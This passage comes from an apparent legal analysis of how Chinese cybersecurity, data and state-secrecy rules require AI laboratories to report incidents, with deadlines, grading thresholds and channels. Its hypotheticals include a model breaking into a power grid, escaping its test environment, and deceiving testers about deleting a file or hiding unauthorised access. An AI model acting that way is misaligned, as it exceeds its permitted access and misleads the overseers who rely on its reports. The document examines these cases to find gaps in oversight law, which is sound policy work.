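Articles 64 and 73 do not excuse an organ or unit from reporting an accident to the authorities. They deal with protection and leaks, and a report that another law requires is not a leak. The authority receives the report in the course of its own functions, so it can also protect the contents as a work secret. Even state secrets can go to a regulator through the proper channel, so it would make little sense to block reports containing work secrets, which are a weaker category.

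Because no measures have been published, it is somewhat unclear how to send the report. The law's restrictions on sending state secrets by courier or over the internet don't apply to work secrets, but a ministry's internal rules may require the use of its own system. A laboratory that isn't sure should ask the ministry which channel to use, but should not let the question delay an urgent report.

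The greater danger is that laboratory staff will misunderstand the restriction. If a manager tells the safety team that the review is a work secret and must not leave the building, a junior engineer may think the team cannot share it with the regulator either. The instruction should therefore name the authorities that are still entitled to the facts.

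## List the reports owed to the authorities and their deadlines

After an accident, a laboratory must send some reports to the authorities within an hour. The most detailed rules are in the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the basic duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures add the procedure and the deadlines.

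### What counts as an incident

Article 12 of the measures defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network or information system, or the data or applications on it, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The event can have almost any cause. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English text of all 14 articles, gives human actions, attacks, flaws in hardware or software, and force majeure as examples. The article does not mention AI, but a model that damages a power company's control systems would fit the definition, whether the fault lay in the model or with the engineers who ran it.

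Network operators, meaning the owners and managers of networks and network service providers, must report incidents. The law defines a network so broadly that companies in almost any industry could qualify, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. A laboratory with its own computing cluster would be a network operator even if it handles no state secrets.

The power company clearly has to report the break-in, because the harm occurred on its network. Whether the laboratory must report too is less certain. Article 12 doesn't require the damaged network to belong to the reporter, but the official form asks for the unit "where the incident occurred", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of victims. The laboratory could still use the form, because it has separate boxes for the reporter's own organisation. Reporting is safer for the laboratory, particularly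 as it may be the only body that can explain what the model did.

The laboratory may also have contractual duties because of Article 5. Operators must require the firms that provide their security, maintenance or similar services to tell them promptly about incidents and to help with the report. If the laboratory was running the model for the power company, it should check their contract for this clause.

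### Grades and thresholds

An annex to the measures grades incidents as particularly major, major, relatively major or general. The table combines the main numerical thresholds for the top three grades from Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) and Yang's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025).

| Harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
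|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops completely | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | Over 24 hours |
| People who lose electricity, water or other essential services | Over 100,000, or 30% of a prefecture | Over 1 million, or 50% of a prefecture | Over 10 million, or 50% of a province |
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
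| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |

Critical information infrastructure means systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The authorities notify operators of these systems, so the power company should already know whether it is one.

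An incident needs to cross only one of a grade's thresholds to reach that grade. The break-in would probably be graded relatively major or major because of the number of people affected by the blackout. It would be graded particularly major if the control systems were critical infrastructure and stopped completely for more than six hours.

Other criteria depend on judgement. A leak of important data (a legal category for data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety) is relatively major if it poses a "relatively serious" threat to national security and social stability. Under the annex, an attack that spreads illegal content through official websites, news sites or large platforms is also relatively major once the content reaches 1,000 reposts or 10,000 views. This would not obviously cover a chatbot that produces banned content without being attacked.

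Some summaries give different figures. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for Japanese companies, gives the lowest infrastructure thresholds as 30 minutes for a complete stop and two hours for main functions. Those figures match the 2023 draft of the measures. An operator who relied on them could fail to report a complete 20-minute outage.

Lawyers also disagree about whether operators must report incidents in the lowest grade, "general". Latham & Watkins argue that the deadlines apply to every event that meets the definition, whatever its grade. Zhong Lun and JETRO read Article 4 as covering only the upper three grades, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) also sets the threshold at the "relatively major" grade. Yang notes that the official reporting website lists only those three grades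 but suggests that a cautious company might also report general incidents until the regulator issues guidance.

The narrower reading fits the text better, because Article 4 requires operators to assess an incident's grade first and then report it if it falls in the top three. The WeChat reporting form, which JETRO translates, has a box for general incidents, but this only shows that the authorities will accept such reports, which operators may file voluntarily.

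### One, two or four hours

The deadline depends on the kind of operator and whether the incident involves critical infrastructure. The last column of the table applies only to major and particularly major incidents.

| Case | Operator reports to | Operator's deadline | Recipient's own deadline to report upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure involved | The department that oversees its protection, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
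| Central Party and state organs and their directly affiliated units | The organ's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Other network operators | The provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours | 1 hour |

The half-hour limit applies to the department that receives the power company's report and must pass it to the national cyberspace administration and the Ministry of Public Security. The regulator makes this clear in its question-and-answer text on the measures. JETRO's table wrongly applies the limit to operators, as does CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents*. CADE also states that nearly every network operator must report serious incidents within one hour, but most have four hours.

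It is less clear when the time starts to run. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts four hours from the incident, while Zhong Lun counts from its detection. Latham & Watkins think the regulator will probably count from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, as it did in earlier guidance. This is the most workable reading, and it fits CBL Translations' version of Article 4, which has the operator assess an incident on becoming aware of it. A laboratory would still gain little by ignoring its alarms, because the Cybersecurity Law separately requires operators to monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months.

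The rules don't mention laboratories, so their place in the table is partly an inference. A private developer or an institute founded by a city would normally have four hours to report. A university directly under the Ministry of Education looks like an affiliated unit of a central organ, which would give it two hours. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to place, because the Academy answers directly to the State Council and the institute is one level below the Academy. Such an institute would be wise to plan for two hours and ask the Academy in advance which office takes the report.

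A laboratory that reports the power company break-in may have only one hour to do so, not four. The one-hour rule covers incidents that "involve" critical infrastructure and does not clearly limit the deadline to the infrastructure's operator.

Besides reporting under the measures, operators must follow any reporting rules for their industry. Zhong Lun gives securities firms and medical institutions as examples. Operators must also tell the police promptly if anyone may have committed a crime. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits breaking into another organisation's network, so a laboratory whose model did so should consider a police report even if nobody intended the break-in.

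The cyberspace administration accepts reports through its 12387 hotline, a website, a WeChat mini-programme, a WeChat account, email and fax. Individuals can also use these channels, and Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity. The authorities must keep the informant's identity secret. An engineer whose director refuses to report could therefore contact the regulator directly, unless the facts are state secrets, which fall under separate rules according to Article 13 of the measures.

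### What the reports contain

Article 7 lists the contents of the first report:

- the organisation and the systems involved;
- when and where the incident occurred, its type and grade, the harm so far, and the measures taken and their effect;
- how it may develop and what further harm it could cause;
- a preliminary view of the cause;
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers, attack paths and vulnerabilities;
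- the next steps and any help needed;
- how the operator has preserved the scene.

For ransomware, the report must also give the ransom demanded, the method of payment and the date.

Engineers may need weeks to work out why a model behaved as it did. If the operator cannot establish the cause, the effects or how the incident is likely to develop in time, it may send only the first two items and add the rest later. The laboratory can report that its model entered the power company's network at 2.10 a.m. and that staff have disconnected it, without explaining why the model did so.

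Sources disagree about how soon the rest must follow. CBL Translations' text of Article 7 allows 24 hours, but Latham & Watkins, Yang and Zhong Lun say only that the operator must supplement the report promptly. The official form, which Yang and JETRO translate, allows 72 hours after the first report. The 24-hour limit may be left over from the 2023 draft. An operator that sends what it knows within 24 hours will be safe under any of these readings, but it must still report important new facts as they emerge.

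The operator must also send a final report through the same channel within 30 days after it finishes handling the incident. CBL Translations, Latham & Watkins, Zhong Lun and JETRO count the 30 days from the end of the response, but Yang counts them from the incident. The final report covers the causes, the emergency measures, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learned. An internal review's finding that the laboratory's director ignored two warnings would be hard to leave out, even if the laboratory regards the review as a work secret.

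### Penalties and leniency

Under Article 10 of the measures, which set no fines of their own, the authorities punish a failure to report under whichever law applies. They must impose heavier penalties if concealment or a late, incomplete or false report leads to serious harm. Those penalties can apply to the people responsible as well as to the organisation.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, makes fines easier to impose. According to JETRO, an operator that neglected its security duties previously faced a fine only if it refused to correct the problem or if the failure endangered cybersecurity. Article 61 now allows a fine for neglecting those duties alone. For the most serious consequences, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million yuan for an individual.

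Yang and Zhong Lun warn of much larger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The authorities can also temporarily bar responsible individuals from senior posts. These penalties are for breaches of that law, so a laboratory would probably not face them over an accident that affected only machines.

Under Article 11, the authorities may, but don't have to, reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. If an AI laboratory's own model caused the damage and its plan deals only with outside hackers, the laboratory might struggle to show that it followed the plan.

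Police inspections may also reveal a failure to report. Xinhua reported that, under rules that took effect on 1 October 2026, police check online and on site whether network operators and data processors have met their legal security duties. Depending on what they find, they can demand corrections, send a warning letter or impose penalties.

### Duties under other laws

The next table adds the duties that exist alongside the measures.

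| Source of the duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 27 | An incident that endangers cybersecurity | The department in charge | 1, 2 or 4 hours under the 2025 measures |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 24 | A security defect, vulnerability or other risk in a network product or service | The department in charge; users too | Promptly |
| Network data regulations | The same kind of risk, if it threatens national security or the public interest | The department in charge | 24 hours |
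| Data Security Law, Article 29 | A data security incident | The department in charge; users too | Promptly |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss of personal information | The department that protects personal information; usually the individuals too | No fixed period, but remedies must start immediately |
| Vulnerability rules of 2021 | A vulnerability in the provider's own network product | The industry ministry's vulnerability platform | 2 days |
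| Work-safety law and its 2007 reporting regulations | A work accident that causes injury, death or direct economic loss | The county-level safety authority | 1 hour after the head of the organisation learns of it |
| Data risk assessment measures of 2026 | Handling important data, even without an incident | The department in charge | Yearly |

A serious accident can also require a report to the county government under the Emergency Response Law.

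The 2025 measures derive from Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the regulator's question-and-answer text calls Article 25, its number before the amendment. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation of the amended law, shows that Article 24 instead requires the provider of a product to report a defect when it discovers one, even if nobody has been harmed. If a laboratory finds that its coding assistant can be made to reveal other customers' files, it must fix the fault, tell users and report it, even if no customer has lost anything.

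The 24-hour limit comes from the *Network Data Security Management Regulations*, in force since January 2025. Latham & Watkins point out that these regulations are broader than the 2025 measures because they cover risks that have not yet caused damage. If someone exploits the defect and causes enough harm, the laboratory must also meet the shorter deadline for incidents.

The privacy law applies to much smaller leaks than the 2025 measures do. Under the measures, a leak is reportable for its size alone only if it exposes at least a million people's records. Article 57 of the privacy law sets no minimum and also covers leaks that may still happen. An organisation whose hospital model exposed 300 patients' records would therefore have to notify the authorities. It could skip telling the patients if its remedies effectively prevented harm, unless the authorities ordered it to tell them.

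The industry ministry, the cyberspace administration and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the vulnerability rules, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Providers must report the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw and its possible effects. The rules were written for ordinary hardware and software, and it is uncertain how far they extend to an AI model's behaviour. They clearly cover a coding error that lets outsiders take over the server running a model, and they might also cover a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training.

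Work-safety law covers physical accidents, such as a laboratory robot crushing a technician's hand. Staff at the scene must tell the head of the organisation immediately, and the head then has an hour to report to the authorities. The 2007 regulations exclude accidents in defence research and production, so a military laboratory would have to look for separate rules. Public institutions, which should include most state research institutes, follow the regulations by analogy.

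Since 20 August, the 2026 risk assessment measures have required organisations that handle important data to assess their risks every year and report the results. They must also promptly assess any major change that could make the data less safe. The department in charge shares the report with the cyberspace administration, which at the national level passes information on to the telecommunications, police and state security authorities. A laboratory's report could show that a model can access data it should not, but the laboratory does not have to check, as part of a data risk assessment, whether the model deceives its operators.

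### What the AI rules add

The Chinese document closest to a set of AI incident rules is an emergency response guide for generative AI services from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final version 15 September 2025, while Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) gives the release date as 22 September.

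The guide sorts incidents into ten types, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Their severity depends on factors such as the importance of the affected services and data and the size of the business losses. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that the guide covers management and technical measures for emergency response.

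The guide doesn't bind anyone by itself. The committee's secretariat issued it as a "practical guideline", which ranks below a national standard, and the preface to a 2021 guide in the same series describes such guides as technical documents on how to put standards into practice. A provider that ignores the guide therefore breaks no reporting duty unless another rule or a contract requires it to comply. The guide could still matter after an accident, because a regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions might compare the company's emergency plan with it.

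Companies may not follow the guide closely. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) found it unclear how far Chinese developers would heed the country's generative AI standards as they rushed to build new models. CSET also saw concern about politically objectionable output as a motive for the standards, so even a developer that follows them may pay less attention to failures of control.

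The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, impose a binding duty to report. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating or transmitting it, correct the model and report to the department in charge. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, and Article 2 excludes research and development that stays in-house.

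The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which says the state supports AI research, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO describes the article as a statement of principle that creates no direct obligations for companies. A regulator could cite it when drafting a reporting rule, but the article itself does not require a laboratory to report a dangerous test result.

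A general AI law is still only a proposal, so it adds no reporting duty. Anyone dealing with an autonomous agent should also check whether the 2026 rules on AI agents require a separate notice and, if so, whether it is triggered by actual harm or by the discovery of a fault.

### Failures that harm nobody outside

Most of these duties arise only if there is damage, a leak or a faulty product. This fits the purpose of the 2025 measures, which the regulator's question-and-answer text describes as controlling and reducing losses from incidents. But some of the most worrying AI failures have caused no loss when staff first discover them.

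None of the duties in the table clearly requires a laboratory to report a test showing that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The test damages no network or data, so the result is not a cybersecurity incident. Nobody has leaked personal information or suffered an injury. The interim measures on generative AI don't apply because the model isn't open to the public.

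Deceptive behaviour can escape the rules in the same way. A model that tells its testers it has deleted a file but has kept a copy may have harmed nothing. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the model does delete or alter data. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents applies when data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or unlawfully obtained or used, and this harms national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. A laboratory is an organisation, so damage to its own records could arguably be enough. However, the plan covers only industry and information technology, and it grades incidents by their wider effects.

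A loss of control can also stay inside the laboratory, for example if a model escapes its test environment and moves through the internal network for 15 minutes before engineers stop it. Latham & Watkins stress that unauthorised access alone may not count as an incident, because the definition requires harm to a system and a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. If the model damaged nothing and took no data, the 2025 measures probably require no report. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law refers more broadly to incidents that "endanger" cybersecurity, but it requires reports only "in accordance with regulations", which here means the same 2025 measures.

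An incident that harms only the laboratory may still have to be reported. A direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $735,000) makes an incident relatively major, and the measures don't require an outsider to bear the loss. A model that wiped out an expensive training run could therefore trigger the four-hour deadline, although the laboratory might argue that its private loss had no negative effect on the economy. Shutting down the laboratory's computing centre to contain the model could also create a reportable incident. If the centre counts as critical infrastructure, a complete shutdown of 12 minutes exceeds the ten-minute threshold.

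Release makes a larger difference, because once the laboratory offers the model as a network product or service, Article 24 requires it to report security defects, vulnerabilities and "other risks". Read broadly, "other risks" would include a tendency to deceive users, and the 24-hour deadline would apply if the deception threatened the public interest. Read narrowly, the term would cover only risks that resemble security defects and vulnerabilities, which would exclude a model that deceives users only about how it reached an answer. The narrow reading seems more natural in a cybersecurity law, but under either reading the laboratory would have to report a model that hides unauthorised access to files.

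In JETRO's translation, the official form lists latent security risks and abnormal events among its incident types, so a laboratory could use the form to describe a near miss. But choosing one of these types doesn't replace the test in Article 12 or the thresholds in the annex, and such a report would probably be voluntary.

A state-linked laboratory may have stricter duties under its funding agreement, its project contract or instructions from its supervising body. A ministry could require its contractors to report every escape from a test environment within a day. Outsiders would seldom see such a clause, and a private developer with no state contract might not be bound by one. If the director of such a private company learned that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, the director would apparently have no duty under the published rules to tell any authority.

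## Work out how secrecy changes an incident report

A laboratory must still report an accident that involves state secrets, but the office, channel and deadline may differ from the usual ones. Under Article 13 of the 2025 reporting measures, as translated by CBL Translations, operators must report incidents involving "national security secrets" in line with "the appropriate agency's guidelines".

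"National security secrets" presumably translates *guojia mimi*, the usual term for state secrets. The meaning of "appropriate agency" is less certain, because the translation is loose with the names of government bodies. In Article 4, for example, a "cybersecurity agency" receives reports about critical infrastructure, but the regulator's question-and-answer text gives that role to the department that oversees the infrastructure's protection. The agency in Article 13 could be the secrecy administration, the laboratory's supervising ministry or several bodies at once, and its "guidelines" could be binding rules. Both terms need checking against the Chinese wording before anyone relies on the article. The question-and-answer text doesn't help, because it never mentions state secrets.

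Whichever agency Article 13 means, it changes where the report goes but does not remove the duty to report. Mayer Brown notes that the main reporting duties come from national laws. The measures rank below those laws, so they could not exempt a laboratory from a duty that a law imposes.

The duty to report is more certain than the deadline. The limits of one, two and four hours come from Article 4 of the measures, and they may not apply to an incident that Article 13 places under other rules. Those rules could set a shorter limit, a longer one or none. The Cybersecurity Law doesn't set a deadline of its own, because it requires reports only "in accordance with regulations".

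### Exceptions in the data and power rules

Article 53 of the Data Security Law applies the secrecy law, along with other laws and administrative regulations, to data handling that involves state secrets. For statistics, archives and personal information, the article requires people to "also" follow the laws specific to those areas, but it omits "also" for state secrets. A lawyer could argue from this omission that the secrecy law replaces the Data Security Law for such data, including the Article 29 duty to report a data security incident.

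Under this argument, neither law would require a report if a model wiped a classified database without exposing it, because the secrecy law's reporting duty covers only leaks. The legislature probably didn't intend that gap. A regulator could also respond that Article 53 covers data *handling*, which the law defines as collecting, storing, transmitting and similar activities, not accident reporting.

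The power industry's network protection rules, *电力行业网络安全等级保护管理办法* (2022), exclude networks that involve state secrets and leave them to the secrecy authorities' rules on classified systems. The general network protection measures of 2007 had already divided the work this way, with the police supervising the scheme and the secrecy authorities responsible for its secrecy side.

The exclusion in the power rules depends on the network, while Article 13 of the reporting measures depends on the incident. A power company's ordinary control systems don't become a classified network when a classified model breaks into them. The company would still have to file its own report within an hour, and it could describe its own logs without using anything the laboratory had classified.

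### When a secret leaks

Leaks of state secrets carry a separate reporting duty. Under Article 61 of the implementing regulations, an organ or unit must take remedial measures at once and report to its superior department and the secrecy administration within 24 hours. The duty applies even to a possible leak, so the laboratory can't wait for proof that somebody read the file.

A local secrecy office that receives the report has 24 hours to pass it up, level by level, to the national administration. The 24-hour limit probably covers all the levels together, so the national administration would receive the report within two days of the discovery. If each office had its own 24 hours, a report from a county could take four days.

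The national secrecy office's measures on investigating leaks, *泄密案件查处办法* (2018), define a leak as a breach of the secrecy rules that lets someone learn a secret they should not know. A breach also counts as a leak if the secret has gone beyond its permitted scope of access and nobody can prove that outsiders did not learn it. The measures predate the current law, so a later version may have replaced them.

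The definition is hard to apply to AI systems. The person who "should not know" is presumably human, so a model that only read a secret file inside the laboratory may not have caused a leak. But if the model copied the file to an outside server, the laboratory would have to prove that no unauthorised person had seen it. The 2018 measures also count it as a leak when an internet-connected computer that holds secrets comes under remote control. If a model took over such a computer, officials could apply this rule even if the model never opened the files.

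A private developer that is not an organ or unit has a looser duty. Article 39 of the implementing regulations requires a network operator that has a leak to start its emergency plan, take remedial measures and report to the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities, but it sets no deadline. The regulations allow fines of up to 500,000 yuan for operators that fail to remedy a leak or to cooperate with investigators, but that clause doesn't mention failure to report.

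### Secret facts and exposed secrets

A failure that exposes secrets differs from a failure whose facts are themselves secret, though one event can be both.

| Event | Leak report | Cybersecurity incident report |
|---|---|---|
| A model damages an outside network, and no secret is involved | No | Yes, by the ordinary route, if the damage is serious enough |
| A model copies secret files to an outside server but damages nothing | Yes | Only if the exposure meets the definition and thresholds; Article 13 then governs the route |
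| A secret model fails in a closed test, and no information gets out | No | Only if the failure meets the definition and thresholds; Article 13 then governs the route |
| A secret model damages an outside network and exposes secret files | Yes | Yes, if the damage is serious enough, with at least the secret part under Article 13 |

Filing a leak report doesn't appear to satisfy the duty to file a cybersecurity report, or vice versa, because no provision treats them as interchangeable and they serve different purposes. Under the 2018 measures, the final report on a leak case covers the secrets involved, the harm, the main causes, the remedies and the treatment of those responsible. The cybersecurity report also covers attack paths, vulnerabilities and the likely course of the incident. A secrecy office might know which grid plan leaked without knowing how the model obtained it.

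Leak investigations are also slow. The secrecy administration has two months for preliminary inquiries and three more for the case itself, and can extend both. This schedule may be reasonable for deciding whom to punish, but it would be far too slow if a model were still active on someone else's network.

The cyberspace regulator's 2023 draft of the reporting measures treated some leaks of state secrets as cybersecurity incidents. Global Times' *China releases document for soliciting opinions on management of cybersecurity incident reporting* (2023) described a top grade that included the loss or theft of state secrets posing a particularly serious threat to national security and social stability. The draft grading guide has the same item. The draft never had legal force, so a laboratory should check that the final annex includes this item before relying on it.

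### An hour to decide

In CBL Translations' version, the measures don't specify who decides whether an incident "involves" state secrets. They also don't require an operator to obtain a ruling, or to tell the cyberspace administration that it has used Article 13. The laboratory would presumably have to decide for itself before the ordinary deadline, which may be only an hour away.

The decision is easy if the failure happened on a classified information system. The implementing regulations require such a system to have a secrecy level, and to pass testing and a review by the secrecy administration before anyone uses it, so the laboratory would know the system's status before the accident. The decision is harder after a failure on an ordinary network, because an engineer may find out only while reading the logs that the model had copied part of a ministry's classified plan.

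A laboratory has reasons to decide that an incident involves secrets. Using Article 13 keeps the report from a regulator that might punish the laboratory, and the regulator may never learn that a report is missing. Individual employees may also fear the penalties for a leak more than those for a late report. But a laboratory that uses Article 13 wrongly has failed to file the ordinary report, and the measures provide for heavier penalties if a late or missing report leads to serious harm.

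The better reading is that an incident "involves" state secrets only if the laboratory can point to a particular secret, such as a marked document or a matter in a classification catalogue, and that a general sense that the project is sensitive should not be enough. This is an inference from the definition of a state secret, which requires a legal procedure, and the departmental rules behind Article 13 could set a different test. A laboratory with classified contracts would benefit from agreeing on the test with each commissioning body before an incident occurs.

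### An open notice and a secure report

A laboratory could send the cyberspace regulator an unclassified notice and put the secret details in a separate report sent through a secure channel. Article 13 makes this somewhat uncertain because it refers to incidents, not pieces of information. Under a literal reading, a single secret detail would take the whole incident out of the ordinary reporting system.

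There are good arguments for splitting the report anyway. The classification provisions require classification to be minimal and precise, so it is hard to justify classifying every fact about an accident because one of them is secret. The reporting measures also allow a short first report when the operator can't yet assess the cause. The network data regulations take a similar approach to data that isn't a state secret. Organisations that handle important data must describe their security incidents in a yearly risk report, but the section on their data handling leaves out the content of the data.

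A summary of a secret takes on that secret's classification, however short it is, so the laboratory has to write the notice from facts that were never secret instead of summarising the secret report. It could probably say, "A program on our test network entered the power company's systems at 2.10 a.m., and we have disconnected it", but probably not that the program was a military model for planning attacks on power grids. If the laboratory's involvement is secret, even the quoted sentence reveals too much, and the laboratory may have nothing it can send openly.

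How a report is sent matters as much as what it contains. The cyberspace regulator does not describe any of its public reporting channels, such as the hotline and email, as suitable for state secrets. Under the 2018 measures, sending a secret over the internet, or by wired or wireless communication, without approved protection counts as a leak. So an engineer who rushes to meet the deadline and emails the regulator a full account of a classified failure could cause a second reportable event.

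The secure report will usually take longer. Documents that contain state secrets must go by the confidential courier system or another approved method, and quoting from them requires approval. For top-secret material, the rules are stricter still:

- at least two people must travel with the documents;
- copying or quoting requires the consent of the body that classified the material or of its superior.

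A laboratory without an approved electronic link could hardly do all this within an hour, so an open notice may be the only way to alert the cyberspace regulator in time. The measures neither expressly provide for such a notice in a secret case nor forbid it.

### Provisional secrecy and work secrets

Provisional classification does not suspend the duty to report. The implementing regulations require a laboratory to protect a matter whose secrecy is in doubt while the secrecy administration decides, but the laboratory can still send the information to an authority by a secure route. The decision could take about four weeks, so waiting for it would defeat the purpose of a reporting deadline measured in hours.

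It is less clear whether a provisional secret triggers Article 13. Strictly, the matter is not yet a state secret, so the ordinary deadline should still apply. But the laboratory can't put the protected details into an online form. The sensible course is to send the unprotected facts on time and the protected ones securely. If the administration later decides the details are not secret, the laboratory should add them to its ordinary report at once.

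Article 13, as translated, does not cover work secrets, so an incident that involves only work secrets stays in the ordinary system. But Article 63 of the network data regulations leaves data handling that involves state secrets or work secrets to the secrecy law and other laws and administrative regulations. A laboratory could argue that this exempts it from the regulations' reporting duties, including the duty to report dangerous product flaws within 24 hours. The secrecy law would not replace those duties for work secrets, because its duty to report leaks covers only state secrets.

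The argument should fail for most data incidents. The Data Security Law outranks the regulations, and the law's exception mentions only state secrets, so its duty to report an incident still applies to work secrets. The laboratory might escape the regulations' fixed 24-hour limit, because the law sets no deadline itself and refers only to reporting as the rules provide. If the flaw also causes a serious cybersecurity incident, the deadlines in the reporting measures apply as well.

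### Who in the government learns of the failure

For leaks, the texts largely support the view that secrecy under these rules keeps the public uninformed while the central government learns everything it needs. The national secrecy administration should hear of a leak within days. The superior department receives a separate copy of the report, so it can't stop the news just by failing to pass its copy on. A ministry may ask that a local secrecy office not handle a case in its system, but the national administration decides, so the request also reaches the central government.

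Other agencies may also learn of an incident. Article 65 of the implementing regulations requires the secrecy administration and other departments to inform each other promptly in secrecy work, and the 2018 measures name the cyberspace, police and state security authorities among the bodies that should coordinate on leak cases. But these duties are vague and set no deadline for sharing. A secrecy official with a report about a stolen plan might see no reason to tell other agencies about a technical flaw in the model that took it.

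The texts give much less support to this view when a failure is secret but nothing has leaked. In that case, Article 61 does not require a report to the secrecy administration, and Article 13 leaves it to other rules to determine who receives a report. If those rules name the ministry that commissioned the project, that ministry could become the only outside reader. It could soften the account before passing it on, particularly if the failure reflected badly on its choices. If the ministry classified the facts itself, it would also decide who could read them.

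The effect of secrecy on an incident report depends on the laboratory. A university directly under a ministry would normally report to that ministry's cyberspace office, so its superiors can already shape the account. A private developer or a city-founded institute would normally report to the provincial cyberspace administration, which also informs other provincial departments of the most serious incidents. Secrecy could keep these laboratories' reports from outside readers.

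Filtering is harder when an incident has a victim outside the laboratory, because the victim provides a second source that an internal failure lacks. In the break-in, the power company's report would reach the police and the department that protects the infrastructure, whatever the laboratory's ministry preferred. The report might not identify the model or explain its behaviour, but investigators would know that something had happened and could start asking questions.

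Staff have a few ways to report without going through their superiors. An organisation that handles important data, or the personal information of more than 10 million people, must have a data security head in its management who may report directly to the authorities. That right comes from the network data regulations, whose exception for state secrets and work secrets may remove it in the cases where it would be most useful. Anyone can also report a suspected breach of secrecy to the secrecy administration, which must protect the informant's lawful rights, but this channel doesn't cover incidents that aren't breaches of secrecy, such as a model deceiving its testers.

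Under the published rules, the duty to report still applies to secret incidents, and news of leaks reaches the central authorities quickly. For other secret failures, however, secrecy can reduce the number of agencies that learn what happened and give a laboratory's superiors more control over how it is described. Article 23 of the Data Security Law requires the departments concerned to respond to a data security incident and promptly publish warnings that the public needs, but a department can't do either if it never receives the report.

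The departmental rules behind Article 13 would show who receives these reports and how soon. Evidence of how a real classified incident report was handled would be even more useful, such as its distribution list, the time each agency received it, and any changes a ministry made.

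## Decide what may be told to the public, staff and foreign bodies

After a laboratory reports an accident to the authorities, it still has to decide what it can tell everyone else. That depends as much on the audience as on the information. An engineer might lawfully show a log to a colleague, but break the rules by posting it online and commit a serious crime by emailing it to a foreign university.

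### The public

Article 35 of the law requires organs and units to carry out a secrecy review before they publish information. Under the implementing regulations, each body must name a reviewing office, set a review procedure and check the material item by item. The reviewer of an accident statement would check the time of the failure, the number of people affected and the cause separately, and could approve the first two and withhold the cause.

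The October 2023 draft of this article also included a sentence banning state secrets from any published information. NPC Observer's chart shows that the legislature dropped that sentence, but Article 5 of the regulations contains the same ban.

Neither text gives the reviewer a deadline, and the penalties encourage caution. Article 67 of the regulations provides for disciplining the staff responsible if a state secret gets out because a body skipped the review or did it carelessly. The secrecy rules have no matching penalty for delaying a safety notice. A laboratory that may need to issue urgent warnings could ask its reviewer to approve a template in advance, with blanks for the time, the place and the precautions.

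A private developer that is not an organ or unit has no duty to carry out this review. But Article 33 requires anyone who produces or spreads information online to follow the state's secrecy rules, so the developer still needs a way to check its statements.

People outside the laboratory may publish first. Article 34 requires a platform that suspects a leak to stop the post, keep the records and report it. If the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities order it to, the platform must also delete the post and carry out "technical processing" of the equipment involved, presumably to remove stored copies. The platform must cooperate with any investigation, so investigators could use its records to identify the author.

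The platform has to act on suspicion, which its moderators can seldom confirm because they can't see most of the classification catalogues. Article 34 does not require the platform to give the author a reason, or to restore a post that turns out to be harmless. The regulations let senior secrecy officials summon the head of a platform that has leaked secrets or has a serious risk of doing so. If a platform fails to remedy a leak or help investigators, the individuals responsible can face fines of up to 100,000 yuan each in serious cases. Because the secrecy law doesn't penalize platforms for removing too much, they will probably take down some accurate posts that contain no secrets.

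The laboratory may have these duties too, because it is the network operator of any public forum it runs for users of its model. If a user posted a screenshot there of model output that reveals a ministry's classified plan, the laboratory would have to take the screenshot down and report it.

### Affected users

Secrecy does not clearly suspend the duty to tell people that their personal information has leaked. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the notice to give:

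- the kinds of information involved, the cause and the possible harm;
- the remedies taken and the steps people can take themselves;
- contact details for the organisation.

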